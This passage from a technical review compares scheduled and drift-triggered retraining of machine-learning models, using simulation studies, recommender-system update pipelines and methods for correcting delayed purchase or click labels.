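Bandit theory usually assumes that each result arrives before the next decision. Suppose the shop instead judges its banners by purchases, which take three days to come in, and has 10,000 visitors a day. About 30,000 results are outstanding at any time. If the purchase rates stay the same, the delay makes the shop show the worse banner at most about 30,000 more times. With a one-percentage-point difference between the banners' purchase rates, that adds at most about 300 purchases to the shop's regret, however long it runs. If the rates change, the shop can lose up to that many purchases again after every change.

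Updating in batches also causes delay. In a batch of B visitors, the first result waits B − 1 rounds and the last waits none. Han and colleagues showed that with adversarial contexts, this delay adds at most about d·B to the regret, where B is the length of the longest batch. With d = 10 and batches of 1,000, that is 10,000, about three times the regret of updating every round. They point out that their results don't directly cover outside delays, such as late purchases, because the learner doesn't choose those or know them in advance.

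### Large neural networks

In a stable world, updates can be spaced further and further apart because a model learns more from early data than from the same amount of later data. This reasoning also applies beyond banners and weighted sums. *Batched Nonparametric Bandits via k-Nearest Neighbor UCB* (2025) predicts rewards from the most similar past cases instead of assuming a weighted sum. Its schedule again balances the regret across batches, and its regret grows as slowly as possible up to logarithmic factors. A newly launched assistant would probably also gain more from an update in its first week than in its fiftieth, unless its users or their questions change.

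The numbers don't carry over to a network with 11 million weights. An information matrix over all the weights would have about 120 trillion entries. With d = 11 million, the determinant formula allows more than a million doublings in a million rounds, so it doesn't limit updates at all. An operator could instead compute the determinant from a few hundred of the network's internal features. That might be a reasonable way to notice unfamiliar inputs, but retraining changes the features, so the proof no longer applies.

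The proofs also assume that each update finds the best fit to all the data so far. Training a large network only approximates that fit, and training it on recent examples alone can damage what it learned earlier. In a bandit problem, the learner also chooses from a list of options or from contexts with a known structure, whereas a chat assistant chooses among practically unlimited answers, and a thumbs down on one gives little information about which other answer the customer would have liked.

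## Do triggers beat schedules in experiments?

In experiments, neither triggers nor schedules win consistently. In the random-walk analysis, a trigger that can measure the error exactly has a threefold advantage. But the triggers in experiments had to estimate it from noisy samples, and some did much worse than a plain schedule. The outcome depends on how researchers set the trigger, what limited the number of updates, and whether they counted the cost of retraining as well as errors.

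### A comparison with budgets and latency

The most detailed comparison is Dasari's, with 3,933 simulated runs. In each run, a classifier makes one prediction per step and learns the correct answer immediately. It can retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times per run, and a new model goes into service 11, 105 or 520 steps after its retraining starts. Dasari compared four rules. The first, a schedule, spreads the allowed retrainings evenly over the run. The second, an error threshold, retrains when the error rate over the last 200 predictions passes a limit. The third retrains when ADWIN, the detector that adjusts its own window, reports a change in the error rate. The fourth never retrains.

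Dasari tested the rules on three data streams. One was artificial and had 10,000 steps, with drift starting halfway through. The new pattern replaced the old one all at once, replaced it over 1,000 steps, or alternated with it every 1,000 steps. The other two streams had 50,000 steps each and came from network traffic and loan data. The classifier had to detect intrusions in the first and predict defaults in the second. Dasari imposed the same three kinds of drift on both.

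In the half of the comparison where the model also made an incremental update after every example, full retraining hardly mattered. On the artificial stream, accuracy after the drift was 77.1% with the schedule, 77.2% with either trigger and 77.4% with no retraining. Dasari counted a difference as practically significant if it exceeded two percentage points and was also large relative to the variation between runs, and none of 54 paired comparisons met that standard. Raising the latency to 2,050 steps did not change this. On the loans, the schedule scored 1.3 points lower than no retraining, because each full retraining replaced a model that had learned from the whole stream with one that had seen only a small recent sample.

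The winning model updated itself at every step, so the name "never retraining" is slightly misleading. The result shows that many small updates can replace a few large ones, at least for a linear model with immediate labels. An operator who has to test each version before release can't apply this result directly.

In the other half, the weights stayed fixed between retrainings, and the choice of rule mattered a great deal. These are the average accuracies after the drift on the artificial stream, in per cent:

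| Rule | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| ADWIN | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Never retraining | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

The schedule's leads under abrupt and gradual drift were statistically significant, but the triggers' leads under recurring drift were not. The triggers' leads are still plausible, because a trigger tends to fire soon after each switch, while scheduled retraining does so only by chance.

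The schedule also had the highest average accuracy on the real data. Under abrupt drift in network traffic it reached 88.4%, against 78.0% for the threshold and 61.8% for ADWIN. But Dasari had only three versions of each real stream, so these gaps are less certain than those on the artificial stream. The drift in the traffic data was also extreme. A model that never retrained was right only 29% of the time afterwards, worse than random guessing, which means that most of the patterns it had learned had reversed.

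### Why the triggers lost

The threshold trigger used 66 to 77% of its retraining budget before the drift, when retraining could achieve little. At the lowest latency, it used its entire budget, an average of 11.7 retrainings, before the drift, so it could not retrain afterward. Its accuracy under abrupt drift was 49.3%, about the same as never retraining.

The limit explains most of this. Dasari measured a normal error rate of 23.8% and set the limit at 27%. An average over only 200 predictions has a standard deviation of about three points, so it would exceed 27% roughly one time in seven even without drift. A limit three standard deviations above normal, as in the chat assistant's simplest trigger, would have been 33%. That would still have caught the abrupt drift, which pushed the error rate to about 51%. The calibration runs also showed that the setting was fragile. With a budget of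 five retrainings, the trigger used all five before the drift on two random versions of the stream and had all five left when the drift began on the third.

ADWIN had the opposite problem, using only 30% of its budget under gradual drift even with the weights fixed. Dasari set its window size to 500. If that was a cap, ADWIN's basic formula requires the error rates in the two halves of the window to differ by about 23 percentage points. The abrupt drift raised the error rate by about 27 points, just above that threshold, which fits Dasari's observation that ADWIN detected it on some random streams and missed it on others. During the gradual drift, the two 250-step halves would have differed by only about seven points. After the drift, error rates would have been high throughout the window, leaving no difference to detect. If the window could have kept the 5,000 steps before the drift, a difference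 of only about 13 points would have been enough after 500 new steps.

Another possible reason ADWIN did badly even when it fired is that it reacts to changes in the error rate, whereas the threshold reacts to its level. If the first model after an alarm trains mostly on data from before the drift, its error rate is high but steady, so no change triggers ADWIN again. A schedule would retrain anyway, with more of the new data each time.

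The same detector can also be far too sensitive. Dasari considered using a public dataset of card transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent, and found that ADWIN used up its budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings. With so few frauds, the error rate varied too much for ADWIN to distinguish noise from drift.

### When retraining takes longer than the interval

Latency caused a separate problem, which also affects schedules, because a retraining can't start while another is under way. With a budget of 20 on the artificial stream, retrainings were scheduled every 500 steps, but at the highest latency each one took 520. Every second retraining was therefore skipped because the previous one was still running, and only about 10 of the 20 took place.

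In general, if the schedule has an interval h and the pipeline takes L, the real interval is

h × (L/h, rounded up to a whole number)

If an online shop schedules its recommender to retrain every night but each run takes 25 hours, it gets a new model every two days. Scheduling a run every 26 hours, or starting each run when the last one finishes, would almost double the number of updates.

Higher latency reduced accuracy only slightly in Dasari's runs. Between the lowest and highest latency, the schedule's accuracy fell by less than one point under abrupt and gradual drift, and by 4.9 points under recurring drift, where a pattern lasted only 1,000 steps. One reason the losses were small is that, with the smaller budgets, the schedule retrained every 1,000 or 2,000 steps and so missed no retrainings. ADWIN was affected more by latency and used only 23% of its budget at the highest level.

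Under abrupt drift, the threshold trigger's accuracy rose from 49.3% at the lowest latency to 71.7% at the highest, because the busy pipeline kept it from wasting its retraining budget on noise. At the highest latency, it averaged 3.7 retrainings before the drift and 4.2 after. The schedule scored about 70% at that latency, so the trigger was at least as good once it had to wait between retrainings. A minimum interval would have had a similar effect without the slow pipeline.

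### How much the design favoured the schedule

When a single drift comes halfway through the run, a schedule always has about half its budget left. If the drift had come after 90% of the run, the schedule would have had only a tenth left, which means no retraining at all with a budget of five. Real services rarely have one drift and one fixed budget. Their budgets usually renew every month or quarter, so a trigger that wastes this month's retrainings can still react next month.

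The main measure also doesn't account for the number of updates, and making fewer of them is a trigger's main advantage in theory. ADWIN's fewer updates would have some value to an operator who pays for each one, but hardly enough to make up for losing 16 points of accuracy under gradual drift.

Other simplifications favoured the triggers. Labels arrived immediately, whereas late labels would delay both a trigger's decision and the data for retraining. The learner was linear, so retraining on a small sample worked quite well, which might not be true of a large neural network. The simulations show convincingly that a badly set trigger can lose to a schedule, but they are weaker evidence about triggers with a sensible limit and a minimum interval.

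### Where a detector cost less than a schedule

Regol and colleagues compared their forecasting method, UPF, with other methods, including ADWIN and a fixed interval tuned on past data. Their results for ADWIN and the fixed interval point to a different conclusion from Dasari's. The table compares the total cost of errors and retrainings under these two methods, averaged over a range of retraining costs.

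| Data | ADWIN's cost relative to the fixed interval |
|---|---|
| Artificial, drift in the correct labels | 5.9% lower |
| Electricity prices | 3.1% lower |
| Artificial, drift in the inputs only | 3.1% lower |
| Spam in online reviews | 1.5% lower |
| Video-game reviews | 1.3% lower |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.4% lower |
| Flight delays | 9.5% higher |

ADWIN had a lower cost than the fixed interval on six of seven datasets, but mostly by small margins, and it lost on the seventh by more than it won on any other. Regol and colleagues didn't test whether these particular differences were significant. This ADWIN setting was also the best of the six detector settings. Two other detectors at the same 5% significance level, KSWIN and FHDDM, each beat the fixed interval on only two of the seven datasets.

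The electricity data allow a more direct comparison because both rules retrained every eight steps on average. Models retrained when ADWIN triggered were right 70% of the time, and those retrained at a fixed interval were right 69% of the time, a difference too small to show which rule is better.

An older comparison had the opposite result. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, who developed the cost-aware method CARA, also tested a tuned fixed interval against ADWIN on nine streams. The fixed interval had the lower total cost on all nine. ADWIN was more accurate on seven, but usually by retraining more often, for instance 43 times instead of 17 on average on data about forest types. On flight delays, both retrained about equally often, 24 times on average, and ADWIN was two points more accurate, yet its total cost was still much higher. The tuned interval grew longer when the cost of retraining was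 high, while ADWIN retrained 24 times regardless.

The studies' results are compatible because each set different limits on the detector. In Regol and colleagues' tests, it had only eight chances to retrain, so it could not waste many. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis gave it about ten times as many chances and applied a penalty for each retraining, and false alarms added the most to its total penalty. Dasari capped the number of retrainings, and the detector's main error was failing to trigger retraining when it was needed.

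The amount of data behind each decision differed too. ADWIN's window in the electricity test held 2,000 records, for which its formula requires a difference of about 11 points between the two halves, compared with 23 in Dasari's simulations. Regol and colleagues also applied ADWIN to the labels instead of the model's errors, and they deployed new models without delay. They chose their fixed interval using only seven earlier steps of data, which is very little for finding a good one. Dasari's schedule needed no search because the budget determined the interval.

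A trigger that accounts for the cost of retraining looks better than any of these detectors. CARA's threshold variant had a lower cost than its fixed-interval variant on six of Regol and colleagues' seven datasets. On the seventh, a set of wildlife photographs, the threshold variant's cost was about 5% higher.

### Photographs, failing disks and shop sales

Other researchers have compared the rules on larger models and on data that drifts naturally. Böther and colleagues ran their retraining system on an image classifier that received school yearbook photographs from 1930 to 2013 in date order. Their drift trigger measures how much recent photographs differ from those at the last update and fires when the difference passes a limit. A variant called AutoDrift sets its own limit, firing when the difference is in the top 5% of the last 15 measurements.

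| Rule | Updates | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 75 | 93.1% |
| Every three years | 26 | 92.8% |
| AutoDrift | 14 | 92.7% |
| Every five years | about 15 | 92.4% |
| Drift trigger, one-day window | 8 | 90.1% |
| Drift trigger, five-day window | 3 | 88.0% |

At about 15 updates, AutoDrift was 0.3 points more accurate than a schedule. The larger saving came from updating less often under any rule, since going from 75 updates to 26 lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. On the titles of about two million scientific papers, where performance declined slowly, a drift trigger with six updates almost matched a schedule of one update every five years. Böther and colleagues also tried triggers based on accuracy. These worked well on the photographs, but were sensitive to the chosen limit on the paper titles. A limit of 70% caused 12 updates and a limit of 75% caused 154, and an operator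 could easily misjudge the limit by five points.

Oddly, on the photographs, a trigger that fired when accuracy fell below 80% did better than one set at 85%, although it fired later. The later update produced a better model, which then stayed in service for some time. Updating as early as possible is therefore not always best when the next update may be far away.

*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) compared the energy use of retraining rules for models that predict failures in data centres. It used records of hard disks from the storage company Backblaze and of computing jobs at Alibaba and Google. The triggers compared the distribution of recent inputs with that of the training data, using all the input features, a compressed version of them, or only the most important ones. These triggers needed no labels, which engineers would otherwise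 have to produce by investigating each failure.

Compared with retraining on a schedule, the best trigger for each dataset cut the energy used for training and detection by about 40% at Alibaba, 10% at Google and 7% at Backblaze. But no single trigger was the best for all three, so an operator who picked one in advance might not have got these savings. The trigger that tested all features was the best at Google, but it never fired at Alibaba, where the model did no better than one that was never updated. The trigger that tested only the important features was the best at Backblaze and Alibaba, but it fired so often at Google that it used more energy than the daily schedule and was slightly less accurate. Detection used less than 4% of the total energy. Training only on recent data, without changing the timing, saved up to 25%.

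In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, a 2025 study of malware classifiers, retraining only after detected drift gave about the same accuracy as retraining at every interval. This is a good result for the trigger if it required fewer updates.

Sometimes hardly any retraining is necessary. In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) tested ten sales-forecasting models on a year of data from Walmart and a year from 46 online and other retailers, with schedules ranging from weekly retraining to none. For most models, never retraining worsened forecasts by less than 5%, and on the second dataset less frequent retraining even improved them. Zanotti attributes this to stable demand in both datasets. Many of the models also took recent sales as inputs, so their forecasts could follow demand without retraining. *The cost of ensembling* (2025)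 found accuracy losses below 3% for combinations of such models.

In Zanotti's results on the Walmart data, less frequent retraining clearly worsened the models' estimates of their own uncertainty, which a shop needs to decide how much spare stock to hold. A trigger that monitored only the accuracy of the sales forecasts would have detected almost no decline, so it probably would not have started retraining.

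An adjustment that takes fewer resources can also make retraining unnecessary. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Li, 2026) studied models that choose among options and act without human review when their stated probability is high enough. Before running the test, Brom and Li registered the prediction that a retraining loop based on Bayesian statistics would beat the best alternative under three kinds of drift, but it did not. Although the loop avoided needless retraining when a change did no harm, recalibrating the probabilities took about the same resources. When a change did harm the model, resetting the required probability in every time window was more likely than the loop to keep accuracy at the promised level. This reset runs on a schedule and takes far fewer resources than retraining.

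### Combining a schedule with a trigger

The failures of the two rules are different enough that a combination is attractive. A schedule still works when the detector misses a change, and a trigger can react before the next scheduled date. The operator sets a maximum age A for the model, a minimum interval m at least as long as the pipeline latency, and an update budget that builds up steadily to some cap. At each check, the operator's program does the following:

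1. If an update is under way, or less than m has passed since the last one began, it does nothing.
2. Otherwise, if the training data of the served model end at least A ago, it starts an update.
3. Otherwise, if the trigger has fired and the budget contains at least one update, it starts an update.
4. Each time an update starts, it subtracts one from the budget. When a new model goes into service, it resets the trigger, including the normal error rate used for comparison.

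Suppose the online shop sets the maximum age A to 14 days and the minimum interval m to two days, and its budget grows by one update a week up to a cap of four. If the trigger never fires in a year, the recommender gets 26 updates. If it fires constantly, the recommender gets at most 56, counting a full budget at the start. The minimum interval alone would allow 182. If the trigger misses a change, an update still begins within two weeks. The budget must grow by at least one update per maximum age, or the scheduled updates would exceed it. Candidates that fail the release gate can still cause the program to exceed the budget, because it tries again after the minimum interval.

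A budget that builds up steadily would have prevented the worst failure in Dasari's simulations. With 20 retrainings over 10,000 steps, at most ten could have started before the drift at step 5,000. But such a budget isn't enough by itself, since the two simple triggers that Piaseczny and colleagues compared with RCCDA had one and still often did worse than a fixed interval.

In the random-walk model, adding a maximum age to the trigger preserves most of its advantage over a schedule. A pure schedule with the same number of updates has 3 times the error of the trigger alone. It has 2.8 times the error of the combined rule if the maximum age is about 2.2 times the average interval between updates, and 2.2 times if the maximum age is 1.4 times that interval. These figures assume a perfectly measured error and no latency, so they show only that the safeguard adds little error when the trigger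 works well.

There is little direct evidence. Dasari lists a schedule with extra triggered retrainings as future work, and none of the other comparisons tests the complete rule, though some come close unintentionally. The slow pipeline that kept Dasari's threshold trigger from failing acted as a minimum interval between retrainings. AutoDrift may have succeeded partly because it behaves a little like a schedule. Even if nothing changed, a new measurement would exceed all of the previous 15 about one time in 16, assuming the measurements were independent, so the trigger would still fire occasionally. Böther and colleagues also made their accuracy and drift triggers update at least every three years during a warm-up period on the photographs, but they didn't measure the effect.

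## How much do recommender systems gain from faster updates?

The sales-forecasting models that hardly needed retraining could adjust to changes in demand through their inputs. Recommenders similarly take a user's recent clicks as inputs, yet several large platforms still update their recommendation models every few minutes.

One reason is that a recommender has to learn about each item separately. It stores an *embedding vector*, a list of perhaps 16 numbers, for every product and every user, and training adjusts these numbers to fit who clicks on what. When the online shop starts selling a new tent, the tent's vector contains nothing useful until some visitors have clicked on the tent and an updated vector has been deployed. Tastes also change quickly. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) contrasts images and language, whose patterns barely change over centuries, with a user's interests,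 which can shift within a minute. Frequent updates are also practical because clicks arrive constantly and label the training examples without manual work.

### Five hours, one hour or half an hour

Monolith is a ByteDance system that keeps training a recommender while it is in use. To test how the update interval affects predictions, Liu and colleagues used a week of ad clicks published by the advertising company Criteo. They trained a model on the first five days and simulated service on the last two, which they split into 10, 50 or 100 consecutive pieces, equivalent to updating roughly every five hours, every hour or every half hour. The model predicted the clicks in each piece, then trained on it before moving to the next. They also scored a model that stopped learning after the fifth day.

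The score was the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen ignored one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

| Update interval | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Updating every five hours gave about two thirds of the gain from updating every half hour. Updating every hour instead of every five added 0.12 points and required five times as many updates. Updating every half hour doubled that number and added another 0.02 points, which may be noise, since the score of the model without updates also varied by 0.02 between the three runs.

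The three scores lie almost exactly on a straight line, with each extra hour between updates lowering the score by 0.03 points. Extending the line to an interval of zero gives 79.81%, so even updating after every click would hardly have improved on updating every half hour. The line doesn't hold for a 48-hour interval, where it gives about 78.4% but the model left unchanged for two days scored 79.43%. On these data, the score falls fastest in the first few hours without an update and then levels off.

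Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval between updates should be as short as possible. Their simulation supports this only weakly, even though it favours fast updates by assuming that training is instant and every label is available immediately. Faster updates might help more on a platform whose items last only minutes than they did with these ads.

The paper also reports a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, comparing continued training with training in batches. On each of seven days, continued training improved the AUC by 14 to 18%. This gain is far larger than in the simulation and hard to interpret. If the batch-trained model had an AUC of 79%, a relative gain of 16% would take it to about 92%. The test is good evidence that continued training helped, but it can't show how much a shorter update interval helps, because the paper doesn't state how old the batch-trained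 model was.

### Two schedules for one model

ByteDance's models take up several terabytes, nearly all of it embedding vectors. Replacing a whole model at once would take a while and require the servers to hold two copies. Monolith instead keeps a list of the vectors that have changed since the last transfer and sends only those, at intervals of minutes. If 100,000 vectors of 1,024 numbers change in a minute, the servers receive about 400 megabytes.

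The *dense weights*, the shared part of the network that turns vectors into a prediction, are deployed once a day, when traffic is lowest. Another hour of data barely changes them, because they take part in every prediction and reflect an enormous number of examples. Few examples affect the tent's vector, so a single click on the tent can change it a lot. Liu and colleagues noticed no obvious loss from combining fresh vectors with day-old dense weights, though they don't report a measurement.

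Monolith still adds new items after a short delay, because it creates a vector for an item only once the item has appeared often enough. It leaves out rare items because they take up memory and contribute little.

The system also tolerates some lost updates. ByteDance backs up its training machines once a day. In Liu and colleagues' example, a thousand machines each have a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, so one fails about every ten days. Each failure loses a day of feedback from about 15,000 of the model's 15 million daily users. The researchers had expected to need far more frequent backups, but found almost no loss in quality with daily ones.

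### What slows updates down

Most large services train on one group of machines and serve users from another, so every update has to cross a network. In *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that more than 10% of the embedding parameters in a ByteDance system changed within ten minutes. The Chinese video company Kuaishou has reported a model of 200 terabytes. If 10% of a model that size changed, a link that carries 100 gigabits per second would need about 26 minutes to move the 20 terabytes, so a ten-minute schedule would fall behind immediately. If transfers can't overlap, the real interval is 30 minutes, and by then even more parameters have changed.

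*QuickUpdate*, by Matam, Ramezani and colleagues, also names model size as a main obstacle to frequent updates at Meta. Their system sends only the parameters that have changed most. Meta has also had slower pipelines. At one stage, a new model took three to six hours to reach users, according to the company's engineering conference site, @Scale (2025). One of the first improvements was to let servers pass the model to one another.

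Tencent's *Ekko* (Sima, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reduced the update delay from tens of minutes to 2.4 seconds. According to the abstract, updates go straight to the serving machines without first going through the slow steps of saving, validating and broadcasting a whole model. Without validation before release, operators have to catch a bad update, including one caused by fake clicks, after it has reached users.

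Starting a training job takes time as well. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, timed a job at Meta that lasted 151.5 minutes on 128 processors. It spent 51 minutes waiting for machines, setting up and compiling the model's code before training began, and only 90 minutes learning from new data. The 51 minutes are roughly the same for a job of any length. Restarting such a job every hour would therefore leave about nine minutes for training each time, which is a strong reason to keep one job running and copy its weights out at intervals. Ding and colleagues have since shortened many of these steps. Across Meta's recommendation models, the share of time spent on new data rose from about 80% to more than 90%.

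Loading a new model can slow responses from the one already in use. *RecoGEM* (2026) describes a recommender that answers up to 60,000 requests per second. Its earlier update method rebuilt the serving program and pushed it to machines that were answering requests, and the slowest responses took two to three times as long during updates. The current method prepares and checks the new model separately, then switches to it in one step, and the delays have disappeared.

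### Training on the serving machines

Yu and colleagues avoid most of the network traffic by training where the model serves users. They noticed that the main processors in ByteDance's serving machines were at most 20% busy. Their system, LiveUpdate, uses the idle time to train a small correction to each vector:

served vector = stored vector + a·B

Here *a* is a short list of numbers for one item, and *B* is a small table that all items share. If each vector has 16 numbers and *a* has four, *B* has four rows of 16. Each row is a direction in which vectors may move, and *a* determines how far this item moves in each. Such a correction is called *low-rank*, and it works because the updates have much in common. In the Criteo data, three to six directions accounted for 80% of their variation.

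The machines keep the last ten minutes of requests and reactions, and train a and B on them at fixed intervals while the stored vectors stay the same. They drop the corrections for rarely used items, which reduces the extra memory to about 2% of the vectors' size. Every hour, a full update from the training machines replaces the stored vectors, because the corrections would otherwise drift away from the main model. When Yu and colleagues ran training and serving side by side without separating them, the slowest responses took more than twice as long. Giving each task its own part of the processor and letting training reuse vectors already in memory removed nearly all of the added delay.

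The LiveUpdate experiments ran on eight machines set up like a production system. Every rule that made updates made them every ten minutes. The table gives the change in average AUC over an hour, relative to sending every changed parameter.

| Rule | Avazu ads | Criteo ads | ByteDance data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | −0.19% | −2.24% | −1.29% |
| Largest 5% of changes | −0.05% | −0.06% | −0.07% |
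| Largest 10% of changes | −0.05% | −0.04% | −0.03% |
| LiveUpdate, standard version | +0.09% | +0.20% | +0.12% |

LiveUpdate's gain was between 0.04 and 0.24% across all the versions tested. Surprisingly, its approximate correction did better than the complete set of changes. It still did better most of the time in a two-hour comparison that ignored transfer times, so fresher weights can't be the whole explanation. LiveUpdate also saved time. With an update every five minutes, sending all the changes took more than 60 minutes of transfer per hour on one dataset, which is impossible to sustain, while LiveUpdate needed three to five minutes of training.

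The loss from not updating is also much larger here than in ByteDance's earlier simulation, where a model of Criteo clicks lost only 0.37 points over two days. Yu and colleagues started from a model trained on the first day of data, whereas ByteDance's model started with five days. A model that has seen little data improves with almost any new examples, so part of the apparent benefit of freshness probably comes from having more data.

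Small gains in AUC can still matter commercially. Yu and colleagues cite reports from ByteDance and Tencent in which AUC gains of 0.03 to 0.07% accompanied revenue increases of 0.4 to 2.4%. They use these figures to project LiveUpdate's effect on revenue but did not measure it.

### Update intervals in 2026

Recent production reports describe update schedules ranging from near-continuous to daily. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Yandex Music that updates the served model every ten minutes. Each update takes tens of minutes to pass through the pipeline, so several are under way at once, and the model's data are usually less than an hour old. This is another split schedule, because a larger, more expensive model is updated only daily. That model supplies training targets and never serves users.

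*TAGR* (2026) covers Kuaishou's advertising for live streams, where an item may be gone within hours. The model trains continually on small batches, and the servers receive its new weights periodically. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes an advertising model whose new weights reach the servers in real time, and attributes better handling of new items to these updates.

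Daily updates remain common. In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) fine-tune an advertising model every day, and in practice it runs one to two days behind. Its error was 0.81% lower than the previous model's, and this advantage shrinks by about 0.05 percentage points per day of staleness, so a delay of a day or two loses only a small part of the improvement.

These reports include live tests with good results, but the tests compare whole systems. Yandex Music gained 1.41% more active users when one model replaced a chain of more than 15 models, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of ten-minute updates.

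### When the purchase comes after the update

Faster updates can miss reactions that arrive late, a drawback the click simulations leave out. Suppose 1,000 visitors to an online shop click on a tent and 1,000 click on a sofa, and 100 in each group eventually buy. Of these buyers, 80 buy the tent within an hour, but only 20 buy the sofa that quickly. If the shop updates its model after an hour and counts everyone who hasn't bought as a refusal, the model will estimate that 8% of visitors who click on the tent buy it, compared with 2% for the sofa. It will then favour the tent four to one, although both sell equally well.

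If the shop waited 30 days before using each click, it would get the correct figure of 10% for both products, but the model would have no click data on products launched in the past month.

How long an operator would have to wait depends on the business. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) examined conversions, meaning purchases or other actions an advertiser wants. For two companies, the longest delays it considered were 18 and 22 hours. In a public dataset from Criteo, most conversions came within a day, but the rest were spread over 12 days.

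Ktena and colleagues compared fresher labels with more accurate ones at Twitter, where users may click on an ad some time after seeing it. They measured how much better a model's predictions were than always predicting the average click rate. The improvement was 8.0% with labels fixed after one hour and 11.2% with labels fixed after nine, so the more accurate labels clearly helped in this test. The test may overstate the benefit of the longer wait, because it used the four hours directly after the training data, when some of the nine-hour labels would not have been ready in a real service. Ktena and colleagues also report, without figures, that delaying updates by even five minutes could be very damaging.

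### Correcting the labels

An operator can update early, without waiting for all the feedback, by correcting for the reactions still to come. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, did this with a second model that predicts how long buyers take to buy. A visitor who hasn't bought counts as a refusal only once far more time has passed than a buyer would normally need, and until then the outcome is treated as unknown.

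Suppose a share p of visitors eventually buy, and buyers take m days on average, with delays that follow an exponential distribution. For a visitor who hasn't bought after t days,

chance of a later purchase = p·e^(−t/m) / (1 − p + p·e^(−t/m))

With a purchase probability of p = 10% and a mean delay of m = 2 days, the chance that a customer will still buy is 9.8% after an hour without a purchase, so the shop has learned almost nothing. The chance falls to 3.9% after two days and 0.3% after a week, when the shop can safely count the missing purchase as a refusal.

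Ktena and colleagues wanted a correction that needs no model of the delay. Because Twitter's training data contain each clicked ad twice, first as a non-click, 1,000 displays with 100 clicks become 1,100 examples, of which 9.1% are clicks. If b is the click rate in this inflated stream, the true rate is

p = b / (1 − b)

which gives 10% again. They call this calibration. Their other successful method gives the examples different weights during training, so that the model learns the true rate directly. With a click rate of 10%, each click counts 1.1 times and each non-click 0.99 times, or 110 against 990.

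In the offline test with the two waiting periods, the weighting method scored 11.5% without any waiting, slightly above the score for the nine-hour labels. In a week of live tests, with new models deployed every ten minutes, both methods raised revenue per thousand ad requests by about 55% compared with no correction. That figure is probably too high for normal operation, because the test ignored advertisers' budget limits. A third correction had done about as well as the others offline but became unstable in the live test after two days of continuous training.

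These formulas assume that the late clicks eventually arrive. When the shop has just launched its sofa, only 20 of the 100 purchases have come in, and the correction returns 2%, the same wrong answer as before. The error is therefore largest for new items, which are also the main reason to update quickly. Chapelle's approach can handle this case if the model accounts for sofa buyers taking longer to purchase.

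Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, build on that approach at Kuaishou, where the advertising model updates every hour but has to predict conversions over 30 days. Each click enters training once, after one hour, and the method uses the relation

share that converts within an hour = share that converts within 30 days × fraction of converters who do so within an hour

For the sofa, 2% divided by 0.2 gives the correct 10%. Later purchases train only the part of the model that estimates the delay. This estimate is easily distorted. On the first day of a big sale, nearly all purchases from the new traffic are quick, because slow buyers haven't had time to buy, and a model fitted to these delays without correction would underestimate how long people take to decide. TWICE accounts for this by using the number of purchases it predicted from the clicks of each earlier period.

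Li and colleagues compared the methods with hourly updates on Criteo's conversion data and on their own company's. These are the AUCs in per cent:

| Method | Criteo | Company's own ads |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, labels after one hour | 83.53 | 90.76 |
| Chapelle's method | 83.66 | 90.90 |
| Best earlier method | 83.95 | 91.60 |
| TWICE | 84.13 | 91.85 |
| Complete 30-day labels, unavailable in practice | 84.26 | 92.26 |

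Complete labels would add 0.73 points on the Criteo data. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, updating every half hour added half as much compared with never updating. The two Criteo datasets record different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an operator who predicts purchases and already updates hourly should correct the labels before trying to update faster.

TWICE also makes waiting less useful. When Li and colleagues lengthened the wait from one hour to as much as 24, the older methods improved, while TWICE's results hardly changed. In a live test on 10% of traffic, TWICE brought 1.9% more revenue and 2.1% more conversions than a production model that already had a simpler correction. Preparing the data took 25 minutes instead of 20, but with four minutes of training, the pipeline still fits within the hour.

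### Why these systems rarely use triggers

None of these services reports a trigger that decides when to update the served model. This may be partly habit. Dasari notes that production systems commonly retrain on a schedule, partly because there is little evidence about when a smarter method would be better. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* provides a little such evidence. Its learned rule beat a fixed schedule with the same number of updates, though on benchmarks rather than in a live recommender.

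There are also good reasons to update on a schedule. If a tenth of the vectors change every ten minutes, a sensible trigger would fire nearly every time, much as a schedule would. A large platform also combines millions of users and items that change largely independently, and in the control-theory results a trigger had almost no advantage under that condition. Because some purchases come late, Li and colleagues couldn't score their eight-day test until the 30-day window closed, and a trigger based on complete purchase labels would be just as slow.

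When a training job already runs continuously, a trigger saves little by skipping one transfer of weights. It could save more on the parts of the model that operators update daily, such as the dense weights, and it could also update them soon after a sudden change instead of most of a day later.

The closest thing to a production trigger is in *Trinity* (2026), a recommender for users the service knows little about. These users behave erratically, and a bad day's data could make the model worse. The system trains a candidate model every day but deploys it only if its AUC is higher than the current model's and its predicted click rates don't become noticeably less accurate. This release gate determines when users get a new model, but it saves no training because each candidate is trained before it is tested.

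Within an update, however, systems often use something very like a trigger to choose what to send. Monolith checks at fixed times and sends only the vectors that have changed, and Matam and colleagues send only the parameters that have changed the most. This is close to periodic event-triggered control, applied to millions of small pieces of the model instead of the whole. In Yu and colleagues' tests, sending only the largest 5% of changes lowered AUC by at most 0.07%. They point out that a rule based on size can overlook small changes that matter, such as the first signs of a new trend.

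## How are language models updated from user feedback?

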